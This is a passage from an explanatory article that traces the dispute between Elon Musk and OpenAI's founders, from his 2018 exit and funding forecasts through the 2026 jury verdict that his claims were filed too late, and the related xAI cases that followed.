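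OpenAI said publicly that Musk was leaving to avoid a conflict of interest as Tesla expanded its own AI work, Fortune (2023) reported.

That was true, but it left out the quarrel over funding and control and made the conflict sound more passive than it was. When Musk resigned, Zilis texted him to ask whether she should stay close to OpenAI "to keep info flowing". He told her to stay "close and friendly", but said they would "actively try to remove three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla". Zilis suggested that Sutskever might be one of them.

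Musk also wrote that there was "little chance of OpenAI being a successful force if I focus on TeslaAI". The Financial Times seems to place this message in late 2017, while Luciano-Adams dates it to the day Musk resigned. The later date fits better with the other texts about recruiting. The talks were over by then, so Musk would have been predicting how OpenAI would fare against a rival he was about to build.

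Zilis told the court that Musk never built the Tesla laboratory, but it got a little further than the "idea on paper" she described. On 25 March she reported to Musk that Karpathy had three candidates for TeslaAI and was drafting a public announcement of a "full-stack AI lab". In the same email she reminded Musk that he was still technically on OpenAI's board and needed to send Altman a one-line resignation, backdated to 20 February.

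She later called the split a "weird halfway breakup", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*. Musk kept paying OpenAI's rent, and Altman kept sending him updates. Altman testified that people at OpenAI wondered what Musk's departure meant for funding and whether Musk "would take a vengeance on us or something", Bloomberg reported.

On 17 December 2018 Altman wrote that OpenAI had enough money for about two years and that he was arranging to move its computing from Google to Microsoft. Musk answered "Sounds good". Nine days later Musk wrote that "without a dramatic change in execution and resources", OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to DeepMind and Google was 0%, "Not 1%". He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He ended by saying he really hoped he was wrong.

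### How the forecasts turned out

Musk was right that OpenAI would need billions of dollars. By March 2019 Altman was telling him about a possible "multi-billion dollar investment", and OpenAI was about to announce a capped-profit company because it expected to need "many billions of dollars". In 2023 Microsoft invested $10 billion in a single deal.

Musk's 0% estimate is harder to judge, because OpenAI did then change its resources dramatically and nobody can know whether it would have failed otherwise. OpenAI wrote in its March 2024 post that Musk left "saying that our probability of success was 0", omitting the condition he had attached in the December email. OpenAI restored the condition in its January 2026 post.

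Musk's claim that Tesla was the only path was wrong. OpenAI raised billions from other sources, and *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that it was worth $852 billion by May 2026. Karpathy had considered other large partners but expected those partnerships to fail because of "incompatible company DNA". He gave Apple and Amazon as examples but did not mention Microsoft.

Karpathy's own forecast was narrower, covering only "sustainable" capital in the decade to January 2028, and it may still prove right. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, testified in May 2026 that the company was "decidedly not profitable", so it still needed investors to fund what Google could pay for out of profits.

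Musk allowed two to three years for Tesla to achieve full self-driving, but when that period ended in early 2021, its cars still needed a human driver to supervise them. If OpenAI had joined Tesla, its researchers would probably have spent much of that time working on cars.

Musk did not use Tesla for this purpose either. He started xAI as a separate company in 2023. It became a subsidiary of SpaceX in February 2026, and in May he announced that he would dissolve it as a separate entity and move its products into SpaceX.

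## Musk's later claims about OpenAI's mission, and how they fared in court, 2018 to 2026

Musk's complaints about OpenAI grew as the company became more valuable. When it announced a for-profit arm in March 2019, he asked Altman only to "be explicit that I have no financial interest" in it. In September 2020, after Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, he tweeted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". In February 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, he tweeted that he had created OpenAI as an open-source nonprofit but that it had become a closed-source company seeking maximum profit.

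Musk first sued OpenAI in early 2024. The federal case that reached trial dates from 5 August that year, according to Law360. In April 2026 he told jurors the matter was "very simple", because "it's not OK to steal a charity", as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. That accusation depends on what the founders intended. Musk has said they meant OpenAI to stay a nonprofit, share its technology and prevent any one party from controlling AGI. He has also said he gave OpenAI $100 million.

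### Whether OpenAI had to stay a nonprofit

Musk's lawyers wrote that he insisted in 2017 that any new entity support the nonprofit's mission. They also relied on his "essentially philanthropic" remark. He made it on the September call with Brockman and Sutskever, while asking how to move to some kind of company.

The rest of the call also gives little support to Musk's later claims. Sutskever mentioned keeping the nonprofit and adding an ordinary company, but he preferred a new entity that would be "beholden" to the mission, which an ordinary company would not be. Musk agreed that this "does sound better". He said that he "would not shut down the non-profit", which "should still exist in some form", and that they must not "lose moral high ground". He wanted it done "as quickly as possible".

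Musk cared about the mission, but in these notes it was Sutskever who proposed tying the company to it, and Musk agreed. Neither treated the nonprofit form as essential. Musk accepted part of this at the trial, testifying that he had supported a for-profit entity but objected to "stealing the charity", according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

OpenAI overstates its case too. It wrote that Musk had agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today". Today the nonprofit controls the company and owns equity in it, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026. Under the 2017 terms, Musk would have had initial control, and the share table that Birchall sent him that September divided the whole company among the four founders and the employees. The nonprofit would have survived without shares or control, a worse position than the one Musk later sued over.

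### Whether it had to be open source

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Musk forwarded his co-founders an email from someone who warned that open-sourcing AI could make it more dangerous. Sutskever replied that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still favoured sharing everything in the short and perhaps the medium term, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

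Musk's one-word reply is weak evidence of a considered view, but he approved much the same position that March. Brockman sent him a draft answer for a *Wired* article, writing that OpenAI would give away its research for now but might later withhold a potentially dangerous technology. Musk replied, "Sounds good". In 2018 he also endorsed the email in which Karpathy warned that publishing might help Google for free.

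Musk therefore knew from the beginning that OpenAI might stop publishing. His complaint about its reasons for doing so is stronger, because in both 2016 exchanges the argument for secrecy was safety, and nobody suggested keeping the technology closed to sell it.

### Whether one person could control AGI

In April 2016 *The New York Times* asked Musk to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called his fears about AI "hysterical". Musk wrote to Teller that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." Ten years later he gave jurors a similar account, saying he had wanted to stop companies like Google from controlling the technology alone.

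Seventeen months after that email, Musk asked for initial control of the company that was supposed to build AGI. According to OpenAI's January 2026 post, he said he needed full control because he had been "burned by not having it in the past". OpenAI has a stake in the dispute, but if its account is accurate, his reason came from ordinary business experience and had little to do with AI.

Musk answers that his control would have been temporary, but he had not guaranteed that. His own conduct counts against him most heavily on this claim. Altman told jurors, in nearly the same terms Musk had once used, that AGI should not be under one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are".

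### How much he gave

In 2023 Musk wrote on X that he had donated $100 million to OpenAI, Bloomberg reported. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, pressed him on whether he had given anywhere near $1 billion. Musk said he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, and that "Without me, it would not exist." The judge told him to answer the question. He then said, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million."

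Savitt's comparison was a little unfair, because the $1 billion announced in 2015 was a joint pledge. But the $100 million was Musk's own figure, and it is more than two and a half times the amount he stated under oath.

Other counts are higher than $38 million. A judge's ruling in March 2025 referred to more than $44 million, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*, and OpenAI's figure is just under $45 million. The difference may be rent, since Ortutay's $38 million covers December 2015 to May 2017, and Musk kept paying for OpenAI's offices until 2020.

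Musk had no need to exaggerate his contribution. In Brockman's notes from November 2017, Musk complains that he had not expected to be "70% of the cash contributions". If that 70% and his $38 million refer to the same money, OpenAI had raised only about $54 million in cash in total.

### Musk's best reply

Musk repeatedly told jurors that he had nothing against for-profit AI companies. He objected to turning a nonprofit into one, which he called "having your cake and eating it too".

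This distinction is real, because in 2017 Musk was proposing a new company whose investors would have received shares for new money, while the nonprofit continued to exist. OpenAI's donors received no shares, and its property had to serve charitable purposes. If the people running a charity use donations to build something valuable and then take large personal stakes in it, they have benefited from free money, for which an ordinary start-up would have had to give investors equity. Musk, the largest early donor, had no stake, whereas Brockman disclosed at the trial that his was worth about $30 billion.

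However, the 2017 plan was less separate from the charity than this argument requires. When Musk asked on the September call what to name the new company, Sutskever suggested "openai", for "continuity of the mission", and Musk agreed. Sutskever also called it "the main entity", and it would presumably have employed the same researchers. Musk can fairly say he would have paid for his shares, but the company would still have started with a name, a team and a body of research that donations had funded.

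Musk also replies that his co-founders hid what they wanted. His best evidence is Brockman's private journal entry for 6 November 2017, written some six weeks after Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever would like to continue with the nonprofit. After a breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that their "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp". He also wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", and that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

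The most damaging line is Brockman's prediction that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". Musk's lawyers quoted the sentence up to "still wanting to do the for profit" but left out the next words, "just without him".

Those three words weaken both sides' arguments. Musk already knew that Brockman and Sutskever liked the idea of a for-profit, since he had spent weeks negotiating one with them, so the lawyers' shorter version overstates what they hid from him. But the full sentence shows that they were thinking of doing it without him, which he may well not have known. Elsewhere in the entry Brockman wrote, "the true answer is that we want him out."

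OpenAI published more of the entry and reads it differently. At the time, Musk was asking Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit on his terms. OpenAI says Brockman was explaining to himself why it would be deceptive to accept those terms and create a company later, and that this is why they never accepted. The longer text gives this some support. Sutskever said his preferences were "not set in stone" and that he could be happy with a nonprofit. He also felt that they "morally should not be kicking elon out". Brockman's list of options put a public benefit corporation with suitable controls first, a well-funded nonprofit second and quitting third.

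OpenAI also wrote that the preference for a company "was not a secret". That is true of a company that included Musk, because Brockman and Sutskever had asked Zilis in October whether one was still possible. The post cites no message in which they told Musk they might want a company without him.

Altman seems flexible in the entry. He had told Musk in September that he still favoured the nonprofit, but in Brockman's notes he tells the other two that if they would not be happy with it, "let's figure out the b-corp".

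The journal is good evidence that Brockman was not fully open with Musk in November 2017, because he was writing for himself and had no reason to make himself look bad. It is weaker evidence of a plan to take over the charity, because Brockman recorded doubts and options and wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk would be wrong.

Musk also dropped the claims to which this evidence was most relevant. On 24 April 2026, three days before the trial began, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed him to drop his fraud claims, according to *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026). His main remaining claim was that his donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for a particular charitable purpose, and that OpenAI had breached it. Gonzalez Rogers had called the existence of such a trust a "toss-up" in 2025, when she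 refused to block OpenAI's restructuring.

### What Musk knew, and when

Musk learned of his co-founders' plans for a for-profit soon after he left the board, whatever they had kept from him in November 2017. On 25 March 2018 Zilis told him that Altman was designing an investment for four or five large companies, with returns capped at 50 times what they put in. In April she described it as "equity that has a fixed maximum return", issued through an unusual subsidiary.

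On 6 March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft of the public announcement and asked whether he had "anything to add/edit". The draft described OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit, and the nonprofit would own everything above it. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment. The draft also said that most of OpenAI's staff now worked for the new company and would receive "startup-like equity".

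Musk had therefore been told the main features of the arrangement he later attacked, including private stakes for employees. In his published reply on 11 March, he asked to be dissociated from it financially and raised no other objection.

At the trial, Savitt reminded Musk of his earlier testimony that OpenAI was not breaking its agreements as long as it capped investors' profits. Musk replied, "It depends on how high the cap is," and said that with a "super high" cap, OpenAI was "really a for-profit at that point" (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*). That is a sensible position, and a cap of 100 times is high by most standards, but Musk had known the number since 2019.

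OpenAI also offered Musk shares in the capped-profit company, which he declined. The evidence is a set of text messages from October 2022 in which Altman and Zilis agree that he had turned the offer down, though each seems to think the other had made it. They were discussing how to answer a message Musk had sent Altman on 23 October, after a news report that investors might value OpenAI at $20 billion. Musk wrote that he was "disturbed", that he had provided "almost all the seed, A and most of B round funding", and that this was "a bait and switch".

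Musk's message used an investor's terms and did not mention safety, openness or the nonprofit. Zilis was not sure what Musk was objecting to. She suggested to Altman that it might be Musk's lack of stock, the continued use of the OpenAI name or the company's direction. Altman told Musk that he agreed "this feels bad", offered him equity again and said he had seen no alternative given the capital OpenAI needed.

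Musk told jurors that his view of his co-founders had gone through three phases: enthusiasm, lost confidence and then, in late 2022, the thought that "these guys are betraying their promise". He also argued that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, according to the Free Press Journal. That argument has some basis, because Microsoft's $10 billion investment came that year, and a small capped-profit company under a charity's control is different from what OpenAI later became. But Musk had watched the first steps of the process his lawsuit attacked, which made his case harder.

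### xAI and the bid for OpenAI

Savitt challenged Musk about his own for-profit companies. Musk said that being for-profit "creates some safety risk" for an AI company, and agreed that this risk applied to xAI, which he had founded as a for-profit in 2023. He also confirmed that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and X were for-profit, and described them as socially beneficial. When asked why he had not started another nonprofit in the eight years since leaving OpenAI, he answered, "I thought I had started a nonprofit with OpenAI but they stole it."

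xAI does not contradict his narrow complaint, because he did not build it from a charity. It does weaken any suggestion that he sued because AGI is too dangerous for companies that seek profit. Gonzalez Rogers made this point to his lawyers when they wanted to discuss AI's dangers in front of the jury. Musk was creating a company "in the exact same space", she said, and people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands". She told both sides to leave the subject alone.

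In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors also offered to buy OpenAI for $97.4 billion. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer on February 14. At trial, Musk's lawyers accidentally opened the way to potentially damaging evidence about the bid by failing to object to a document during his cross-examination (Atkins 2026, *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*).

The nonprofit would have received the money from a sale of its assets, so Musk was not attempting what he accused Altman and Brockman of doing. But he was asking a court to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose while trying to put its work under a group he led that included private investors.

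### The verdict

The jury began deliberating at 8:30 AM on 18 May 2026 and finished within two hours. All nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have decided otherwise, but she adopted its finding at once and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" supporting the finding and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed for the same reason.

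According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that jurors answered only the questions about timing. OpenAI won without any ruling on whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had breached it, or whether Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He filed in federal court on 5 August 2024, so OpenAI had to show that the alleged harm occurred before 5 August 2021 for the first claim and before 5 August 2022 for the second. The American Bazaar gave 14 November 2021 as the cutoff for a third claim. This was probably the claim against Microsoft, because the date is exactly three years before Musk's amended complaint.

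Musk sent his "bait and switch" message after all three cut-off dates. On its own, the message would have been consistent with his account of a late discovery. The jurors gave no reasons for their finding, but it must rest on earlier events. Zilis's updates in 2018, the draft announcement in 2019 and Musk's own tweet about Microsoft in 2020 all came before the earliest cut-off.

### Since the verdict

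Musk wrote on X that the judge and jury had never ruled on the merits, "just on a calendar technicality", and added, "The only question is WHEN they did it!" He promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He was right that they had not ruled on the merits. Calling the decision a technicality is less fair, because the jury had to consider when the events he complained of took place, and his side had argued that he did not understand them until much later.

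An appeal would be unlikely to succeed. Gonzalez Rogers said that the timing was a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury on such questions. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, law professor Shubha Ghosh said that such rulings can be appealed only in "a very rare circumstance".

News coverage up to early December 2026 does not establish whether Musk filed the appeal, and no outlet seems to have reported a decision on one. Unresolved claims in the original case may have delayed it. SFist (2026) noted that the verdict left open Musk's claims that OpenAI and Microsoft broke antitrust law when raising money. In federal court, a party usually has to wait for a final judgment on every claim before appealing. The trial did not improve his prospects on the antitrust claims. Swift (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers said she had learned from it that "there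 is a lot of competition in this particular industry".

Musk's companies have two other disputes with OpenAI that are easy to confuse with this one. In June 2026 a San Francisco judge dismissed a suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of inducing a former engineer to steal trade secrets. xAI appealed that ruling to the Ninth Circuit in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

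The other case is in Texas, where X and xAI accused Apple and OpenAI in 2025 of conspiring to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September 2026 on undisclosed terms. A jury in Fort Worth is due to hear the claims against OpenAI in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report.
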